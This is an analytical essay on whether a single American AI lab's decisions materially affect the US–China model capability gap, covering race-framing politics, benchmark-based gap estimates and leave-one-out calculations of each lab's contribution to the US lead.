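# Does One AI Lab's Decision Change the US–China Capability Gap?

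## What does a lab claim when it says its own decision matters for the race with China?

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are in the United States or China. The most capable models at a given date are called the frontier, and the capability gap is the distance between the best American model and the best Chinese one. Analysts state the gap in points on an index of test scores or in months. A seven-month lead means that a Chinese model reaches a given level seven months after an American one did. American companies have cited this gap to defend military contracts, faster releases and requests for lighter rules. Each defense relies on the claim that one company's decision changes the position of a whole country.

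Five American companies, usually called labs, work at or near the frontier. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded, makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, built the Llama models, and Elon Musk's xAI (now also SpaceXAI) makes Grok. Among the Chinese labs, the start-up DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model rivalled recent American ones. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, publishes its Qwen models partly to win customers for its cloud business. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, earns most of its revenue by installing models on its customers' own machines. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes the Chinese labs as commercial rivals that compete with one another far more than they coordinate, though he adds that the state can direct them when it sees a critical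 national interest.

### How the race framing entered US policy

American alarm about Chinese AI dates from 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by critics of the race framing, describes how companies used that alarm. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people at most kinds of work.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

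The US government took up the theme soon after. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended a five-fold increase in Pentagon AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. President Trump kept the focus on rivalry with China but changed the policy response. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and in July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Its aims included fewer regulatory barriers and faster military procurement. Democrats have used similar language. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Senator Chuck Schumer alongside Vice President Vance and Senator Ted Cruz.

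House Speaker Mike Johnson was still using this framing in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress. Johnson argued that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Official policy was less focused on competition than such remarks suggest. Later that month, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the technology, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

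Accepting the framing does not by itself settle what a company should do, because people who accept it have drawn opposite conclusions. Anthropic cites China as a reason to sell fewer advanced chips abroad, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case a lab makes for a particular decision looks like this:

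1. A US lead over China in AI is valuable.
2. This decision enlarges that lead, or keeps it from shrinking.
3. The gain to the lead outweighs whatever else the decision costs.
4. Therefore the lab should take the decision.

Nearly all the public evidence concerns the value of a lead. The fullest statement from a lab is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for the end of the decade. Anthropic argues that powerful AI would let the Chinese Communist Party automate repression and strengthen its armed forces. It adds that if a Chinese lab had built the first model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, Beijing would have had a tool to use against American infrastructure. Anthropic also expects a close contest to push labs on both sides into releasing models with less safety testing. It recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation (training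 a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and promotion of American AI abroad, all of which depend on government. The paper does not show whether the national lead would grow if Anthropic, or any other lab, released a model a month earlier.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts". That may be true, and it would be a reason to care about any decision that changes the lead by a month. But it doesn't establish which decisions have that effect, and this omission is easy to miss when the language is urgent.

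The value premise is also usually stated too loosely. A lab's decision could add some weeks of lead, so the premise should be about the value of those weeks, not the value of being ahead at all. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suppose that the contest has momentum, meaning that each step further ahead is worth more than the one before. This would be true if better AI sped up the growth that pays for still better AI. A country that is already far ahead then gains a great deal from pushing harder, while two level countries gain very little, because their first investments bring only small advantages that the other side can match. This conclusion depends on the assumption about payoffs. If the contest had a sharp finish line and one winner, a small push between level rivals could decide the outcome, although Goldstein and Salib would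 answer that level rivals then have the strongest reason to call off the contest.

### Is there a race at all?

It therefore matters whether the race has a finish line. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, deny that it does, and they add that knowledge in AI spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without disclosing its methods. The release still showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that knowledge of some technologies spreads slowly, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but in those fields the advantage depends on factories and craft knowledge. They think the best argument for a lasting lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. But they doubt that it would bring the runaway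 growth a permanent lead requires, because hardware and electricity would run short.

Other critics question whether China has the same goal. The Transformer history points out that Beijing's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and that the state has made no concerted move to pool computing power for it. Graylin likewise sees American labs pursuing AGI while Chinese firms spread cheaper models through industry. *Global Times* has published similar objections from Chinese experts, for instance in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), though a state newspaper has an obvious interest in the point. But a strategy document does not determine what companies will build, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to reach AGI. A lead would also still have military uses even if the other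 side had a different goal.

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and Arbel and Tokson accept that American superiority can be beneficial "on the margin". They object to the habit of letting that benefit override the ordinary weighing of costs. Nobody in the dispute has produced a figure for how much lead is enough. When Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington, no one had a clear answer, and she inferred from their policies that the implicit one was "the larger, the better". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks on which capabilities, by how much and for how long the United States would need to lead. These points are all compatible with a modest version of the value premise, that some lead is worth something. If the labs are granted that much, the main question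 is what effect their decisions have.

### Three comparisons that get confused

One comparison is between the United States with fast AI development and without it. Speaker Johnson had this comparison in mind, as did Amodei when he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Even at the national level, the effect of a slowdown on the lead is disputed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that restricting American labs' inputs would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, since Chinese labs draw so much on American advances. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that weaker American models would leave Chinese labs less to distill and less worth stealing.

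A narrower comparison is between the United States with a given lab and the United States without it. Anthropic's founding rationale takes this form. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be "if we didn't exist". He is writing about risk, not the US lead over China, but people often defend a lab's importance to the country in the same way.

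The narrowest comparison keeps the lab the same and changes one decision. It is the only comparison relevant to a reversal, in which a lab drops a pledge or changes a policy, because the lab will still exist and the country will still develop AI whatever the lab decides. If a lab responds to criticism of a contract by describing a world in which America has stopped building AI, it has not addressed the criticism.

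Three kinds of decision come up most often:

- **A defense deal.** Scale AI, a supplier of training data whose chief executive warned Congress about Chinese military AI, received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022; Google's withdrawal of its pledge not to build AI for weapons belongs in the same group.
- **A regulatory exemption.** OpenAI cited competition with China in 2025 when it asked the government to loosen copyright limits on training data.
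- **A faster release.** The clearest recent case runs in reverse: in November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models.

### Marginal effect, replaceability and materiality

Economists call the narrowest comparison the marginal effect of a decision. It is the difference between what happens if the lab makes the decision and what happens if it does not, with everyone else free to respond in both cases. If G₁ is the capability gap with the decision and G₀ the gap without it, the marginal effect on the US lead is G₁ − G₀. Only one of the two gaps ever occurs, so the other has to be estimated.

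Anthropic's delay shows why the national effect can be smaller than the effect on the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that no safety incident had forced the delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose a lab would reach a new capability *m* weeks before its nearest American rival, but delays by *d* weeks. If nobody else changes plans, the United States reaches that capability later by the smaller of *d* and *m*. A six-week wait by a leader with a three-week margin therefore delays the country by three weeks, and the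 same wait by a lab that was going to be second does not delay it at all. If the leader's margin is three months, a six-week wait delays the country by the full six weeks, so having several labs does not automatically remove the effect.

Other labs do change their plans, and replaceability is the extent to which they would do what one lab declines to do. The number of capable labs is a first indication of it. In an interview with ChinaTalk after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, Amodei counted three to five US companies able to build frontier or near-frontier models. Goldstein and Salib named four. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counts at least ten new or updated models from the major American labs in September 2026 alone. A count of releases shows only that some kind of substitute exists. A rival's model may be weaker, or unsuited to the customer who wanted the original.

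Rivals' reactions can also enlarge the effect of a lab's decision. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If restraint spreads in this way, one lab's delay could slow several. One lab's speed can likewise push others to move faster. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", and thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own racing induces others to race. Neither measures these effects, and Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but both are right to count rivals' reactions among the effects of a decision.

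Almost any choice by a large lab will have some effect, so we call an effect material only if it exceeds the error in measuring the gap and is significant compared with the effects of national policy. The measurement error is considerable. Graylin estimates the gap at two to three months, while the ChinaTalk analysis estimates about seven and would add two more because American labs often keep their best models in-house for a while. A six-week effect is smaller than that adjustment alone.

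Measurement error cannot be the only test. An effect too small to detect could still be real, and a perfect instrument could detect a gain of two days that no government would care about. The second yardstick is therefore needed as well. The ChinaTalk analysis draws on estimates by IFP, a think tank, that America's roughly sixteen-fold advantage in computing power should by itself yield a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation gives Chinese labs back about six and a half. Stopping distillation entirely would then add up to six and a half months to the lead, and a six-week delay that changed the national lead by the full six weeks would have about a fifth of that effect. Anthropic gives a higher figure, a lead of 12 to 24 months if government closes off both distillation and illicit access to chips, but it is campaigning for those measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make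 America Lose The Race With China* applies the same kind of test to safety rules, comparing a cost of perhaps 1 or 2 percent with a ten-fold advantage in computing power. These yardsticks are rough, and the evidence on distillation in particular is thin, but they provide a way to check a lab's claim if the gap itself can be measured.

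## How large is the US–China capability gap?

Estimates published in 2026 range from Chinese models being almost level with American ones to being about nine months behind. They differ mostly because people measured different things. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most useful measure for judging a lab's decision because it puts models from different years on one scale, which lets analysts express a gap as time.

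### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics or programming. No single benchmark works well for the whole period since 2023, because every good model now scores near 100% on the easy ones and older models score close to zero on the hard ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score.

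The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics for exams in which different students answer different questions. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes how Epoch applies it. Each model has one unknown capability, θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty *d*, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope *a*, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is then:

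score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. Models do not all have to take the same tests, and a high score on a hard test is stronger evidence of capability than the same score on an easy one.

Epoch sets its arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better. A single score also hides how a model's ability varies between tasks. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was among the best models at writing efficient code for graphics chips, but according to scaling01 it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

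### From points to months

By Epoch's estimate, the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 points a month. Dividing a gap in points by 1.25 therefore gives the gap in months of progress at the recent pace. Take Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026 and which has a score of 151.60 in a table by Epoch AI. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which has a score of 159.35:

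(159.35 − 151.60) ÷ 1.25 = 6.2 months

Another way to measure the gap is to look up when American models passed the Chinese score. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.45 that November. Kimi K2.6 scored between them, so it was between five and eight and a half months behind. Analysts will report the low figure if they match it to the American model just above and the high figure if they match it to the one just below. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line through each country's best models and compare the lines, which avoids this choice but smooths over any sudden jump.

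The two methods can give quite different answers. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones (those whose developers keep the parameters private) by an average of 8 points and four months. At 1.25 points a month, an 8-point gap would equal 6.4 months. The answers probably differ because the best score rises in jumps. If an American lab raised it by 8 points in one release four months ago, a rival that now scores just above the old level is four months behind but almost 8 points short.

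These figures all measure how long ago American models reached the capability that Chinese models have now. A forward-looking gap measures how long Chinese labs will take to match today's best American model, which is closer to what a lab needs to know when it considers a delay. The two can differ widely. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the backward-looking measure, but forecast that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The 90% range for that forecast is about 9 to 14 months.

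### The main measurements

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours gives a similar figure of six and a half months across dozens of tests.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also uses item response theory, in a simpler form without slopes, and gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with an error of 28 points. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The closest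 American match for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI's newest overall comparison is more favourable to China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. In hacking alone, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months.

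The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result for hacking with separate tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed as well as American models four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it performed as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer of those tests.

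Stanford University, by contrast, called the gap effectively closed in its 2026 AI Index. It put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena leaderboard, where people choose between two models' answers. Kimi K3 also looks close to the frontier on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Using that index, scaling01 calculated a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

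| Source | Models compared | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 8 points |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US frontier | Tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US frontier | Tests in four fields | About 6 months |
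| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed frontier | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US frontier | Estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US frontier | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Stanford, 2026 | Best Chinese and US models | Public votes | 2.7% |

### Why the estimates disagree

Stanford's figure measures people's preferences. Most people who vote on Arena ask for things that any strong model can do, and their votes partly reflect tone and layout. The percentage is also hard to interpret because Arena's rating system, like the one for chess players, has an arbitrary zero point. At ratings near 1,500, a 2.7% difference is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This narrow preference doesn't measure how the two models compare on work that most voters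 never ask for.

Percentage gaps between task scores have a different problem, which is that they shrink as tests become too easy. On the three mathematics tests that CAISI used, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average score was about 2% below GPT-5.5's. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it was 44% below. An average over tests that are mostly too easy would make the two models look nearly equal.

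The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was level with two-month-old American models in DeepSeek's own results, but eight months behind in CAISI's. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests are not public, so developers could not have trained on those questions. CAISI is an American agency and may not be neutral about a Chinese rival, but it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up, and the British hacking tests support its finding. Of the 35 benchmark results Moonshot published for Kimi K3, scaling01 counted 24 that tested either vision or work as an agent (multi-step tasks that a model carries out by itself) and none that tested hacking, biology or chemistry. Agent tasks and short coding problems also make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which helps explain why Kimi K3 does so well on it.

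Nearly all of these estimates use release dates, so they omit the time labs keep new models in-house. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese labs also test models internally before release, so release dates misstate the gap only to the extent that the two countries' delays differ.

The gap between open-weight and closed models only approximates the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps have been similar in 2026 because the best open-weight models have been Chinese and Chinese labs' closed models have been no better. For example, the open Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher on the ECI than the preview of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. But if an American lab published the weights of a very strong model, the open–closed gap would narrow without any progress in China.

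### The course of 2026

By early summer the gap seemed to be narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put Chinese models 6% behind US models in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described China as rapidly erasing the American lead. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

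Government testers were less impressed with Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers did not convert these results into a lag in months, and their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because it relies on one benchmark. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), nevertheless contrasted the assessment with Moonshot's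 claim to have matched Claude Fable.

By mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth place as newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI overtook it, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Between Chinese releases, the backward-looking gap grows by one month every month, then drops when a better Chinese model appears. The gap will therefore look smaller just after a major Chinese release than just before it, even if both countries are progressing at the same steady rate.

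The autumn reports disagree on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. On 9 October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Seven weeks later, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) described a widening gap of up to nine months, which he linked to export controls, immature Chinese chips and action against distillation. He compared Claude Fable 5.2, which had an index score of 65, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 47.

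An 18-point difference on an index is not a 3% gap, so the two reports cannot both describe the same thing on the same scale. The method behind Ahmed's index also changed during the year, so comparing its July and November scores cannot show how much the gap widened. He cites an Epoch estimate of a six- to seven-month gap, which is close to the average since 2023. The evidence therefore fits a gap that narrowed in the summer and then returned to its usual size, and it does not yet establish that China has fallen further behind than usual.

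### Adoption, cost, manufacturing and military use

A country can lead in model capability and still be behind in other parts of AI. Qian argues that Americans who fear losing to China often confuse capability with resources such as electricity and talent, or with results such as commercial use. She thinks most of these advantages would do little to change who has the best models. They may still determine who gains most from AI.

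Chinese models are often cheaper to use. CAISI compared costs on seven tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of them, though the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A long simulated hacking run cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, although DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far.

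Low prices and free downloads have made Chinese models popular abroad, including in the United States. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a Mozilla report, describes these models as somewhat weaker than American ones but much cheaper. American companies still have more users and far more revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

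Manufacturing could favour China. Many factory tasks do not need the best model, so a country with more industry could get more value from models that are six months old. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity. However, Qian points out that electricity cannot make up for missing chips. None of the benchmarks measures how well firms use AI in production.

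The military value of AI depends on what armed forces have adopted, and for some uses, reaching a fixed level of ability matters more than which country ranks higher. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems without human help once it had initial access, and this is true however far ahead the American models are. Military value also depends on how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which scaling01 argues would be limited in a conflict by the number and speed of its chips. Two countries with equally capable models could therefore have very unequal forces.

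### What size of change is too small to detect

ECI scores have wide margins of error. In Epoch AI's table, the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and the one for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 155.8 to 167.5, so the two overlap. If the errors in the two scores were independent, their difference of 7.75 points would have a margin of error of roughly 8.5 points either way, or nearly seven months, which is too wide to be sure which model was better.

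That calculation is too pessimistic. The intervals for most 2026 models extend about 3 points down and 8 points up, which suggests that much of the error is common to all of them and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Revisions to past scores are a more practical guide to the uncertainty in the gap. In Epoch AI's table of models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 9.4 points. In a later edition, which includes models from the spring of 2026, the lead was 7.0 points. The estimated gap shrank by 2.4 points, or almost two months, although neither model had changed.

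Six weeks of progress at the recent pace is about 1.7 points, less than that revision. Changes in the gap of less than about two months are therefore too small to detect with the ECI, and even a change of three or four months would be doubtful if based on a single pair of models. For Kimi K3 alone, the 90% interval around scaling01's preliminary score is 4.3 points wide, or about three and a half months of progress. Epoch's seven-month figure is more reliable than any one comparison because it averages over many releases, but it is of little use for measuring the effect of a decision about one release. No published index can confirm or refute a lab's claim that such a decision would change the national lead by a few weeks.

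## How much of the US lead would disappear without one lab?

The index cannot detect the effect of one release decision, but it can show how the gap would change without any of a lab's models. A leave-one-out estimate recalculates the gap with one lab's models deleted from the record and nothing else changed. If the gap barely changes, a single decision by that lab is unlikely to change it much either.

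We calculated the estimates below from Epoch AI's table of models up to the end of June 2026, so they exclude Kimi K3 and the newer American models. Some scores differ from those in the previous section, which came from other editions of the table.

### How the calculation works

On 30 June 2026, for example, the best American model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with 161.3 points, and the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.2, a gap of 8.1 points. Without OpenAI, the best American model would have been Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 161.0, and the gap 7.8 points. OpenAI therefore added 0.3 points to the lead, or about a week of progress at the recent pace.

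In symbols, let U be the best American score, U₋ᵢ the best American score without lab *i*, and C the best Chinese score. The lab's contribution is:

(U − C) − (U₋ᵢ − C) = U − U₋ᵢ

The Chinese score cancels out, so the leading American lab's contribution is its margin over the next American lab, and every other American lab contributes zero. This is harsh on a close second such as Anthropic, whose contribution for 30 June is zero even though its best model was only 0.3 points behind the leader's.

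The full standings on that date show how close the substitutes were:

| Lab | Best model | Score | Points behind the leader | Months behind, at 1.25 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 154.3 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
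| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 9.2 |

All five American labs were ahead of every Chinese lab, but three of them only narrowly. These gaps can change quickly. On 7 April 2026, Meta's best model with a score was still Llama 4 Maverick, which was a year old and almost 25 points behind the leader. Meta released Muse Spark the next day, cutting the gap to about 3 points. A lab that looks like a poor substitute may therefore become a good one with its next release.

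### The answer depends on the date

OpenAI mattered far more six weeks earlier, in mid-May, when its GPT-5.5 Pro was 9.9 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model at the time. The next American lab was Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.3 points. Without OpenAI, the US lead would have halved to 4.9 points, a loss equivalent to four months of progress.

OpenAI's best model was the same on both dates, but its contribution to the national lead almost vanished within seven weeks of the release of GPT-5.5 Pro. This was entirely due to new models from Anthropic, another American company. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, cut OpenAI's margin from 5.0 points to 3.0, and Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, cut it to 0.3.

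The most dramatic case is late January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, with 139.7 points. The best American model was OpenAI's o1, with 142.7, so the United States led by 3.0 points. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was the best model from any other American lab and had only 136.3. Without OpenAI, China would have been 3.5 points ahead, and it would have stayed ahead for five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. (xAI's Grok-3 mini would have ended the Chinese lead five days sooner if we counted it from its announcement.)

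The size of the actual US lead in January 2025 also depends on whether we date models by announcement or release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Counting o3 from its announcement would raise the US lead over R1 from 3.0 points to 7.4 and further increase OpenAI's contribution. We use release dates throughout because they better reflect what people could use at the time.

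### Averages over eighteen months

An average over many dates is harder to manipulate than a single date, since a lab that wanted to show its importance could pick mid-May 2026 and a critic could pick 30 June. For each day from 1 January 2025 to 30 June 2026, we measured the gap between the best American and Chinese scores, removed one lab, and recorded how much the gap changed.

| Lab deleted | Average gap | Change |
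|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 points | – |
| OpenAI | 4.1 points | −2.4 |
| Google | 6.3 points | −0.2 |
| Anthropic | 6.5 points | 0 |
| Meta | 6.5 points | 0 |
| xAI | 6.5 points | 0 |

OpenAI is the only lab whose absence would have made a noticeable difference. Without it, the average gap would have been 2.4 points smaller, a reduction of more than a third. That is a little under two months of progress at the recent pace. Over a quarter of the total loss comes from the first eight weeks of 2025, when o1 had no close American rival. Without those weeks, the average loss is 1.9 points.

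Even this result is borderline under the two tests for a material effect. The largest contribution of any lab is only about the size of the revision described in the previous section, and removing all of OpenAI for a year and a half reduces the US lead by about three-tenths of the amount the ChinaTalk analysis attributed to distillation.

Revisions can also change which lab appears indispensable. In the mid-2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro led Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 1.3 points at the end of 2025, so removing OpenAI would have reduced the US lead by 1.3 points, while removing Google would not have changed it. In an earlier edition from Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro was 2.0 points ahead of GPT-5.2, so only removing Google would have reduced the lead.

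The choice of models to count has a similar effect. OpenAI sells "Pro" models, enhanced versions of its ordinary flagships. Without them, the best American model on 30 June 2026 would be Claude Fable 5, 2.4 points ahead of the standard GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's contribution would be 2.4 points and OpenAI's would be zero. The confidence intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro (158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5 (158.2 to 169.2) are nearly identical, so we cannot tell from the data which lab was ahead.

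The zero for Anthropic is especially uncertain. The table lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, but gives no score for it. If that model was stronger than GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic held the lead for part of the spring, and the estimate wrongly credits that lead to OpenAI. A lab that adds nothing to the general score could also be well ahead in one field, such as hacking.

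### How long other American labs took to catch up

We can use the same data to measure a lab's contribution in time. For each new level that one American lab reached first, we can compare how long another American lab took to reach it with how long a Chinese lab took.

| Model that set the level | Score | Next American lab | First Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI, December 2024) | 142.7 | Google, 98 days | Alibaba, 220 days |
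| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | 144.9 | OpenAI, 22 days | Alibaba, 122 days |
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | 147.1 | xAI, 84 days | Moonshot, 286 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 150.0 | Google, 103 days | Z.ai, 243 days |

Without OpenAI, the United States would still have reached the level of o1 about four months before China, GPT-5 about four and a half months before, and o3 more than six months before, because an American rival matched each model before a Chinese one did. The US lead would have shrunk by roughly three months each time.

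OpenAI released nine models that took the American lead between December 2024 and June 2026. By the end of June 2026, other American labs had matched eight of them, after six weeks to more than five months, with a median of 12 weeks. The median is longer than the average of just under two months because it covers only levels that OpenAI reached first. At other times, Google led or a rival was just behind, so OpenAI's absence would have reduced the US lead only slightly.

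A different company provided the substitute each time. xAI was the first to match OpenAI's o3, and Anthropic was the first to match GPT-5.2 Pro, although Google might have seemed the obvious replacement for OpenAI in early 2025. Predicting that some American lab will catch up is therefore easier than predicting which one.

### Removing two labs, and dividing up the credit

The effect of removing two labs together can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects. On 30 June 2026, removing OpenAI reduces the US lead by only 0.3 points and removing Anthropic doesn't change it, because in each case the other lab's best model remains. Removing both reduces the lead by 6.2 points, about twenty times the sum of the separate effects. The best remaining American model is then Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is only 1.9 points ahead of Qwen3.7-Max.

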